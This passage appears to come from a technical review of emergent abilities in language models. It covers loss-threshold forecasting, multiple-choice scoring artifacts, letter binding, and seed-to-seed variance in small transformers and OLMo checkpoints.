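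Snell and colleagues fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA and checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats. To find out how far ahead the method works, they removed the most advanced checkpoints and repeated the fit.

| Benchmark | Error using all 3B checkpoints | Furthest successful forecast, in compute |
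|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 nats | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 nats | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 0.064 nats | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 nats | 1.9 times |

These are real forecasts of when a score will rise above guessing level, because most of the models used to make them were still at that level. Three of the GSM8K checkpoints were slightly above it, though they still scored under 3%. But the method can fail abruptly when the latest checkpoints are removed. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. On MMLU, removing the last two left an error of 0.076, but removing three raised it to 0.664.

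The 0.1-nat tolerance is also generous. In a further test, the researchers used Meta's Llama 2 models to forecast performance on APPS, a hard set of programming problems. They placed the bend at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, and estimated that reaching it would take about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats means a nearly threefold error in model size. They could not check the APPS forecast.

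Snell and colleagues leave open why finetuning moves the bend. They found that adding examples to the prompt did not move it, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Changing the weights did move it, even when they allowed only the simplest kind of change to each weight matrix. This might mean that the ability is already nearly present and finetuning brings it out, or that finetuning speeds up a change that pretraining would have made later.

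The method also assumes that loss determines how well a model performs after finetuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found exceptions among models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. In three of five groups, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after finetuning. Forecasts may therefore fail if a developer trains the large model with different settings from the small ones.

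### What the average loss leaves out

Loss and test scores are closely related overall. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. But a high correlation across very different models does not guarantee that loss predicts scores well on a single task.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, dispute that average loss is enough to predict a model's accuracy on a task. The standard method fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each task, with average loss as the only input. They instead trained a small neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the logistic curves, even though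 the curves used the true future loss. On MMLU, the logistic curve's error was 3.57 points, only slightly below the 3.87 points from always predicting the average accuracy in the training data.

These results don't refute Du and colleagues, who compared models trained on one corpus. Hu, Pan and colleagues fitted each logistic curve to models from 24 different datasets, so some of its error must come from differences between the datasets. About 90% of their improvement came from using past accuracy and a more flexible predictor, and only 10% from the token losses. Past accuracy is also least useful where a threshold matters most, while a model is still guessing, because its accuracy is then flat and gives little sign of when it will improve.

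### A fixed loss for a fixed corpus

For models trained on the same text, pretraining loss predicts abilities better than size or compute does, and exam scores start to rise at roughly the same loss in models of different sizes. But the loss at which an ability appears changes with the training data, the tokenizer and sometimes the prompt, so there is no universal threshold.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain why scores on MMLU and C-Eval start to rise only at a certain loss, since two continuous scores also stayed at guessing level until the loss reached that threshold. But the models improved gradually after that, so these exams are not a clear case of learning dynamics causing an abrupt gain. On GSM8K, errors compounding across steps could produce the whole threshold, and no published test rules that out.

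## Multiple-choice scoring and the role of wrong answers

Du and colleagues found that exam scores stayed at guessing level until the loss fell to a certain value, even when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores. Those scores still compare the right option with the wrong ones, so they also depend on what a model learns about the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained how this comparison makes scores harder to predict.

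### One question through four scores

Evaluators usually calculate accuracy on a multiple-choice question in four steps:

1. Take the log probability the model gives to the right option after reading the question.
2. Convert it to a probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share.
4. Score 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

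Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the options are carbon dioxide, oxygen, nitrogen and helium. Five models answer it, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before.

| Model | Carbon dioxide | Oxygen | Other two together | Log probability of right answer | Share | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0 |
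| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.91 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −3.22 | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −2.53 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −1.83 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 1 |

The probability of the right answer, carbon dioxide, doubles from each model to the next, so its log probability rises in equal steps. Accuracy stays at zero for four models because the probability of oxygen, a wrong answer, rises too. A model might learn that the question is about gases and plants well before it learns which gas plants take in.

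Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly each score correlated with training compute across a family's models and checkpoints. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation for the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. The correlation for the share was that high on only about 40%, and the correlations for accuracy were lower still. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

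Some of the last drop is unavoidable, because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1. Even if a question flips once from wrong to right and never flips back, its rank correlation with compute is at most about

√(3q(1 − q))

where q is the fraction of models that get it right. This is 0.87 if half of them do and 0.75 if a quarter do. The share has no such limit, so the fall from 90% to 40% does come from the wrong options.

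These correlations show whether a score rises with compute, but not how suddenly. A score that rises slowly and then jumps still has a perfect rank correlation if each model trained with more compute scores higher than the one before. The study therefore gives a better explanation of why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast than of why they jump.

### What the Brier score cannot restore

The Brier score has no pass mark, but evaluators calculate it from the shares, so it loses the same information. In the example, the score gets worse, stalls and then improves sharply, while the log probability of the right answer rises evenly. In the real data, replacing the share with the Brier score had little or no effect on the correlations.

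The advice to use continuous scores needs a qualification. Switching to the Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but on another task a change in one wrong option could make the Brier score itself jump. A jump in the Brier score therefore doesn't show that the model suddenly learned the right answer.

The log probability of the right answer is easier to forecast, but it can rise while a model is still guessing, as it did for Mamba on ARC-Challenge. Suppose an exam has four lettered options, and a small model gives each letter a probability of 0.01 because it puts most of its probability on other tokens. A larger model gives each letter 0.25. Both models are guessing, but the log probability of the right letter is 3.2 nats higher for the larger one.

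To explain why a score moved, researchers need the log probability of every option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, which suggests that it might be possible to forecast the probability of each wrong option. But at any given probability for the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

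They also argue that these variations don't average out over a benchmark. If the right option has a share of 0.4, the model is correct when the other three have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6. The average share of the wrong options therefore doesn't determine the accuracy. But a jump requires many questions to flip at about the same scale, and nothing about wrong options in general implies that they will.

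### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found evidence of the effect that Zhao warned about, in which a mix of easy and hard questions makes the total score stall and then rise. They tested 56 models on MMLU and divided its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their score for each question is

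−(1 − share)²

which is zero for a perfect answer and ignores how the model divides the rest among the wrong options.

As compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell at first and then recovered, while scores on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The table uses invented shares and two equal groups to show how such trends can combine.

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
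|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The average stays near the level of guessing for three models and then rises sharply, although scores in both groups change throughout. It stays flat because the two groups' opposite trends cancel out, and it rises once scores on the easy questions stop falling. This pattern can appear without a pass mark and without the model learning any skill suddenly. However, averaging can't make the later rise steeper than the rises within the groups, so it explains the flat stretch better than the rise.

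Wu and Lo found opposite trends, to varying degrees, on MMLU and five BIG-Bench tasks, all of which had shown jumps in accuracy. With their continuous score, overall performance improved smoothly on a Persian question-answering task but still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic.

One suggestion is that hard questions contain a distraction that larger models fall for before they learn to avoid it. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat "doesn't flow from". The smaller models gave the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". That fits with the models overlooking the negation, but they also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, "cold to hot ever", which overlooking the negation would not favour.

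For easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which a network's test error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows. The comparison is based only on the shape of the curve, and they did not test whether the mechanism is the same.

The sorting may have produced part of the pattern. Wu and Lo ranked questions by the average score of the models below the jump, and then plotted the trends of those same models. Suppose three models of increasing size have no ability to answer the questions, and each happens to give the right option a share of either 0.35 or 0.15. Models next to each other in size give the same share on three quarters of the questions, while the smallest and largest do so on five eighths. If the half of the questions with the higher averages is labelled "easy" and the rest "hard", the average share goes from 0.31 to 0.34 and back to 0.31 in the easy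 group, and from 0.19 to 0.16 and back to 0.19 in the hard group. These trends cancel exactly, and they appear even though none of the models can answer the questions. They arise because the middle model resembles both of the others, so its shares have the most influence on the ranking.

Real opposite trends may also exist, and the example does not cover the rise after the plateau. Ranking the questions by an outside measure, such as how often people answer them correctly, would help separate the two effects.

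Wu and Lo also used the groups for forecasting. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump, then averaged the curves and converted the result to accuracy. On three tasks, this predicted the rise better than an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy. But they located the jump by eye on the full accuracy curve and chose the form of each curve to match the trends they had seen. A developer who hasn't yet trained the larger models couldn't do either.

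### Knowing an answer and giving its letter

On lettered exams such as MMLU, a model also has to match its answer to the right letter. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this ability symbol binding. They test it by shuffling the options, since a model with this ability should choose the same answer however they are ordered.

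Language models seem to choose an answer and find its letter in separate steps. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Immediately after the last option, a probe could identify the position of the option the model would choose, but when the researchers reassigned the letters, the probe at that point no longer predicted the right letter. The letter became readable only in later layers, close to where the answer begins.

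Multiple-choice questions can also be scored without letters, by comparing the probabilities of the answer texts. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, scored OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU both ways during training. The model beat guessing early on when scored by answer texts, but with letters it did no better than guessing until about 400 billion tokens. After that point the lettered score overtook the text score, which levelled off. Among 15 finished models tested on ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight also scored close to guessing with letters but above it with answer texts.

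So a flat score on a lettered exam, even a continuous one, is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar effect beyond exams. They compared easier and harder ways of testing the same ability in 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the easier test is the usual BLiMP comparison of sentence probabilities, and the harder one asks the model which of two sentences is more grammatical and has it reply "1" or "2". The harder tests generally lowered scores, especially for smaller models. This difference by model size was statistically significant in three of the four areas they tested, but in the Pythia family the gap between easier and harder tests hardly changed with size. In ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B, abilities also appeared earlier in training on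 the easier tests. The size at which an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on what else the test requires of the model.

Scoring by text isn't a neutral measure of knowledge, though. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 recent models without worked examples.

| Benchmark | Average accuracy with letters | Average accuracy with answer texts |
|---|---|---|
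| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how an event continues | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks | 60.3% | 78.0% |

Scoring the answer letters works better for exam questions, which often require the model to compare the options. The option "none of the above", for example, makes no sense unless the model can see the others. Scoring the answer texts works better when the right option is the most natural continuation. A longer answer usually has a lower probability, so evaluators have to choose how to correct for length. Adding worked examples narrowed the gaps between formats but often didn't close them.

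Gu and colleagues recommend testing each model in both formats and reporting the better result. This keeps the long flat stretch in the lettered score out of the reported curve, but the curve can still bend where models begin to score higher with letters than with answer texts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, follows the same standard but uses only letters for MMLU, because all the models it compares score much higher that way.

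### Is the format learned abruptly?

If a model learned to answer by letter all at once, its scores on many multiple-choice exams would rise together. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* reports what may be such a case. Its test questions contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", and are followed by four lettered colours. A version of OLMo 7B scored near chance at step 80,000 and nearly 100% at step 100,000. OLMo models of this size train on roughly 4 million tokens per step, so the jump came between about 320 and 400 billion tokens. Lettered MMLU scores began to rise sharply at close to the same point in a related model.

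Part of this jump comes from the pass mark. All 105 questions test the same skill, so the model is likely to start getting most of them right at about the same time. Before converting its scores into probabilities, a model gives each letter a raw score called a logit. If the right letter's logit is higher than each of the other three by d, its share is

1/(1 + 3·exp(−d))

If the right letter's logit exceeds that of each of the three wrong letters by d, its probability among the four is 0.35 for d = 0.5, 0.71 for d = 2 and 0.95 for d = 4, but accuracy is 100% in each case. In the published results, this gap was still small at steps 100,000 and 200,000 and widened substantially only with much more training. Accuracy had reached its ceiling while the model's preference for the right letter was still weak. The published gaps don't show whether that preference first appeared suddenly or had been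 growing before step 80,000.

The format also does not make all of a model's knowledge available at once. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, asking about each in six formats. They dated the emergence of each format to the first checkpoint at which the model reliably retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

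| Format | Training step |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | 85,000 |
| Choosing from four numbered options | 99,000 |
| Choosing which of two numbered options is wrong | 868,000 |

The checkpoints are about 14,000 steps apart, so ordinary multiple choice came only one checkpoint after open questions. The negated version took almost nine times as long as the ordinary one, even though it also uses numbered options.

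Elhelo and colleagues then checked whether facts the model could already retrieve in one format were available in another as soon as the model became competent at it. They were in 72% of testable cases for ordinary multiple choice and 42% for the negated version. The model therefore had to learn some facts separately for each format. These dates and percentages depend on a cutoff for reliable retrieval, so they show the order of learning but not how abrupt it was.

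Further training on exam-style questions also changes the scale at which scores start to rise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found that newer models seem to do better on MMLU than older models with the same compute partly because their developers prepared them for such tasks. After they adjusted for this, accuracy began to rise at much smaller scales, and they report that emergent behaviour largely vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric could not explain. The result fits the idea that small models often lack familiarity with the task more than knowledge, but it doesn't separate learning to answer with letters from the other things such training teaches.

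The finetuning experiments of Snell and colleagues have the same ambiguity. MMLU has no training set, so they finetuned models on its test questions and evaluated them on its validation questions, which gave the models practice at both the subjects and the format. But finetuning also moved the bend on GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice, so practice at choosing letters can't be the whole reason it works.

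### What a jump on a lettered exam means

MMLU scores most likely stay flat at first because small models can't yet use the lettered format, at least in OLMo, where researchers have tested the same model with and without it. The later rise is a real change in the model, but it is better evidence of the model's ability to choose among listed options than of when it learned the facts. Opposite trends on easy and hard questions may also contribute to the flat stretch, though the evidence for them is weaker.

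There is not yet good evidence that learning dynamics make this ability appear abruptly. The colour test shows a jump only in accuracy, and the gap between the letters kept growing long after that jump. Measuring the gap at closely spaced checkpoints before step 100,000 would show whether the ability itself appeared abruptly.

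## Adding longer numbers, with hundreds of seeds

Most published curves of score against model size use one training run per size. If runs with the same settings can end very differently, a jump on such a curve may be partly luck. To test this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times at each size. They presented the final version, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

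In their main task, models train on additions of numbers with up to 35 digits and then have to add 40-digit numbers. Two features of the format make this possible. The answer begins with the ones digit, so the model can work out each carry before it needs it. Each digit also has a label for its place, which helps the model find the digits to add. In this format, 34 + 28 = 62 becomes

a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8 > a1 2 a0 6

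The labels start at a random point, so the model also practises with labels that it will need for longer numbers.

The researchers varied either the number of layers, from 1 to 12 with eight attention heads each, or the number of heads per layer, from 1 to 12 with six layers. They trained each size 200 times with different seeds, continuing until the models had converged on the training lengths. The differences between runs therefore reflect how well each model's method extends to longer numbers.

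### Two groups of runs

At many sizes, some runs got most of the 40-digit additions right, others got almost none right, and few landed in between.

A grammar task in the same study shows how this can happen. Models learned to turn statements into questions, and most of the training examples fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model therefore gets nearly all such sentences right or nearly all of them wrong, depending on which rule it has learned. The training examples do little to favor either rule, so the seed can determine which one a model learns. Similarly, a method of adding can work for 35 digits but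 fail for 40.

### How one run per size can mislead

Suppose a share q of the runs succeed, with an average score of s, and the others have an average score of f. The mean over all runs is

mean = q · s + (1 − q) · f

If q and s rise gradually with size, the mean does too. But the most common result is close to f when most runs fail and close to s when most succeed, so it jumps when q passes about one half. The table shows an invented example in which failed runs score zero.

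| Model size | Chance of success | Average score of successful runs | Mean of all runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 40% | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 60% | 36% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size could see any of several curves. If every run from size 2 onwards succeeds, the scores climb smoothly through 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90%. If every run before size 6 fails, the scores stay at zero and then leap to 90%. Each of these outcomes has a probability of about 4%. More often, the scores leap at an intermediate size. In 39% of cases, they rise, fall back to zero at a larger size, and rise again.

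The real results followed this pattern. Whether the researchers added layers or heads, the most common score on 40-digit additions jumped at a certain model size, while the mean rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues count a run as successful if it scores over 20%. Above a minimum size, the share of successful runs and their average score also rose more gradually.

They show the effect of luck with a second task, in which models count from one number to another. Among 250 seeds, they found one whose scores jumped as the models got larger and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. They measured the jump with the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to BIG-Bench. These two curves are the extremes of what can happen, so they don't show what is typical. Each curve uses the same seed at every size, but this doesn't connect the runs, because the same seed gives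 models of different sizes unrelated starting weights.

In the counting task, larger models also seemed to get worse at one point. As four-layer models became wider, their mean score rose, fell and recovered. The average score of successful runs kept improving, so the dip came from a lower chance of success. With one run per size, a researcher could easily have concluded that wider models count less well.

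### The same split in a continuous score

Exact match could make small differences between models look like two separate groups, because errors compound over the digits. On 40-digit answers, a model that gets each digit right with probability 0.9 solves 1.5% of the problems, and one with probability 0.99 solves 67%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each run by the largest loss on any single token of an answer. This score has no pass/fail threshold and does not compound over the digits. In the example above, the two models' losses are 0.11 and 0.01 nats, both close to zero, whereas a model that gives a correct digit a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. The runs still split into two groups on this score, so the scoring did not create the split.

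The largest loss emphasises a model's weakest step, so a model that adds correctly except at one position would have a high loss and join the failing group. The check shows that failing runs get at least one token badly wrong, but they may still have learned much of the method. An average over all the tokens could hide such a failure, as edit distance can in ordinary arithmetic.

Runs could also split into two groups because they learn a skill at different times. In the copying tests of Baherwani and colleagues, the seed affected when a skill appeared. Suppose a skill takes 4,000 steps to rise from 10% to 90% of its full strength, and the midpoint of the rise is equally likely to fall anywhere between steps 10,000 and 50,000, depending on the seed. If training stops at step 30,000, 45% of the runs have almost fully learned the skill, 45% have barely begun, and 10% are in between. If a larger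 model learns everything 8,000 steps sooner, the share that has almost fully learned the skill rises to 65%.

An S-shaped learning curve with random timing would therefore produce two groups of runs and a gradual rise in the chance of success. The addition runs stopped at 30,000 steps, but they had converged on the training lengths by then, which makes it less likely that the failing runs just needed more time. Training some of the failing runs for much longer would help settle this.

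### A minimum size for any success

No run with fewer than three layers, or with only one head per layer, succeeded at adding 40-digit numbers. At three layers or two heads, a group of successful runs appeared at once. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task.

They located it by measuring how far the distribution of scores at each size was from that of the largest model. In a simplified case, failed runs score 0, successful runs score 1, and every run of the largest model succeeds. The measure, called the Wasserstein-2 distance, is then

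distance = √(1 − q)

The distance is 1 when no run succeeds, 0.89 when a fifth do, and 0 when all do. In the experiments, it fell sharply at the minimum capacity and more gradually afterwards, including at the size where the most common score jumped.

The minimum size is well below the size at which most runs succeed, because training still has to find a solution even when the model is large enough to hold one. Suppose the task needs at least two heads, and each head has a 10% chance of learning a crucial attention pattern. The chance that at least one of h heads learns it is 1 − 0.9^h, which is 19% for two heads and doesn't pass one half until there are seven. This mechanism is invented, but it shows how the chance of success can rise gradually above a hard minimum. In a 2024 workshop paper with the same title as the 2025 version, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade reported that extra depth mainly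 affected the chance of success, while extra width improved the average successful run.

The minimum size is only approximate. If 200 runs all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 1.5%, so smaller models may succeed very rarely. The sizes tested are also far apart. Going from two layers to three increases the layers' parameters by half, and going from one head to two roughly quadruples them. The minimum also depends on the task. On counting, one-layer models of every width were nearly perfect at the training length but failed at twice that length, while two-layer models already split clearly into two groups.

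This threshold is the study's closest match to the original idea of an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. But a researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably put the jump in the wrong place. If only a fifth of runs succeed at the minimum size, the researcher has an 80% chance of concluding that that size is too small.

### Restarting a language model

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated repeated runs using the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. They did this 20 times for each mixture and tested the resulting models on MMLU, where the original model scores 39.5%.

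When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most restarts scored close to zero. At 10%, the restarts split into one group near zero and another at or above the guessing level of 25%. Above 20%, all of them did better than guessing. The restarts also fell into separate groups on log loss, so the pass mark did not create the split.

At the 10% mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 always relearned the task. The researchers conclude that larger models acquire the ability more reliably from the same data, but the larger model went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice, so the comparison is not entirely fair. The split also may not appear in every model. An early version of the paper describes a gradual transition in the larger model as the share of exam questions rose from 0.01% to 0.5%, because some restarts answered only some of the questions in the right format.

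Even in the smaller model, the split is mostly about format, because a model scores near zero, far below guessing, only if it rarely gives a valid letter. As in the earlier evidence on learning to answer by letter, the model may have the knowledge before it can express it. Log loss does not separate knowledge from format, because on a lettered exam it can improve while a model is still guessing. The right letter's share of the probability given to all four letters would be a better test of knowledge.

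Resetting a layer is also a limited substitute for pretraining. All the restarts begin with the same lower layers, which already contain most of the information the original model had learned, so they may vary less than models trained from scratch. But they have to relearn, from relatively little data, how to produce answers, which could make them vary more. The experiment resembles the situation He and colleagues studied in Pythia, where hidden states contained information that the output layer could not yet use. It is therefore better evidence about how a model learns to produce answers than about how it acquires knowledge.

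Full pretraining runs have shown less variation, at least on average scores. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with different seeds had average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Only two of the 50 Pythia runs by van der Wal and colleagues stood out, and both had spikes in their training loss. But an average over many tests can hide one on which the runs split into two groups. The harder tests in the Pythia study could not have revealed such a split, because models of every size scored no better than guessing. Those models have at most 410 million parameters, and nobody has repeated the pretraining of a much larger model often enough to look for two groups on a hard test.

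### Switching back and forth within one run

Even a single run may not settle in one group. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus. They designed tests in which a superficial pattern suggests one answer and working out the problem gives another. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved sum that breaks the sequence. For example, after 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, the pattern suggests that 68 − 60 is 4.

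After 2.17 trillion training tokens, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got 81% of these questions right. At 2.19 trillion it got none right, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Accuracy swung similarly on other tests and in both families, but stayed stable on ten ordinary datasets. In another test, the prompt contained about 90 facts about a historical figure without naming him. The model named him correctly about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, swung between 20% and 95%.

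Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. To check whether the choice of metric could explain it, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one, and the swings remained. Accuracy's all-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the full explanation, but the change inside the model could still be moderate. Suppose the two answers share all the probability, and the correct one's log probability goes from 1 nat above the other's to 1 nat below it on every question. Accuracy falls from 100% to zero, and the difference in probability goes from +0.46 to −0.46. Because the wrong answer is tempting for the same reason on every question, a modest shift can change many answers together.

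The researchers also found that one further training step hardly changed the results, even with a high learning rate, so step-to-step noise does not explain the swings. But neighbouring checkpoints in the sums example are 20 billion tokens apart, and the model could have changed gradually between them. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them.

They explain this as competition between general and superficial methods for limited capacity inside the model, with recent training data affecting which prevails. When they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either pattern-matching or generalization, it behaved more consistently in the intended way. With randomly chosen data, it kept switching. This suggests that the data matters, but the experiment covered only one test and did not identify the competing parts. In an earlier online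 version, Wen and colleagues described the modes as distinct algorithms carried out by distinct circuits, which behavioural tests cannot establish. The model also does not switch as a whole between two modes, since a checkpoint that generalized well on one dataset often did badly on a similar one. Across checkpoints, the correlation between results on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43.

The switches can affect later training. Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same further training on maths, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier one was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful reply (53% against 21%). The comparison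 covers only two selected checkpoints, but it suggests that the result of a safety test on one checkpoint may not hold for another from the same run.

### What the seeds change in the debate

These results count against the view that continuous scores generally turn jumps into smooth progress. The addition runs split into two groups even in token loss, and the swings in OLMo 3 remain under a continuous score. But proponents of that view are right that a gradual change can lie behind a sudden one. In the addition study, the chance that a run succeeds changes gradually, which researchers can see only by training many models.

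The results also fit poorly with the view that a skill appears at a particular size because models of that size learn it abruptly. Above the minimum capacity, models of the same size can succeed or fail, and the size at which performance jumps in a single series of models depends partly on chance. Baherwani and colleagues checked that their Pythia models kept the ability to copy once it had appeared, but the OLMo 3 results show that models can lose some skills after learning them.

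For adding longer numbers, learning dynamics explain the abrupt gains better than the choice of metric does, because runs of the same size learn different solutions and the scoring does not create that difference. The jump between sizes looks sharp partly because single runs are plotted, although there seems to be a real threshold at the minimum capacity, where successful runs first appear. It is much less certain that the jumps reported in large language models have the same cause. The Qwen restarts show mainly that seeds affect how a partly reset model relearns an answer format, and the published curves for GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM come from too few runs to separate the effect of chance from the effect of size.
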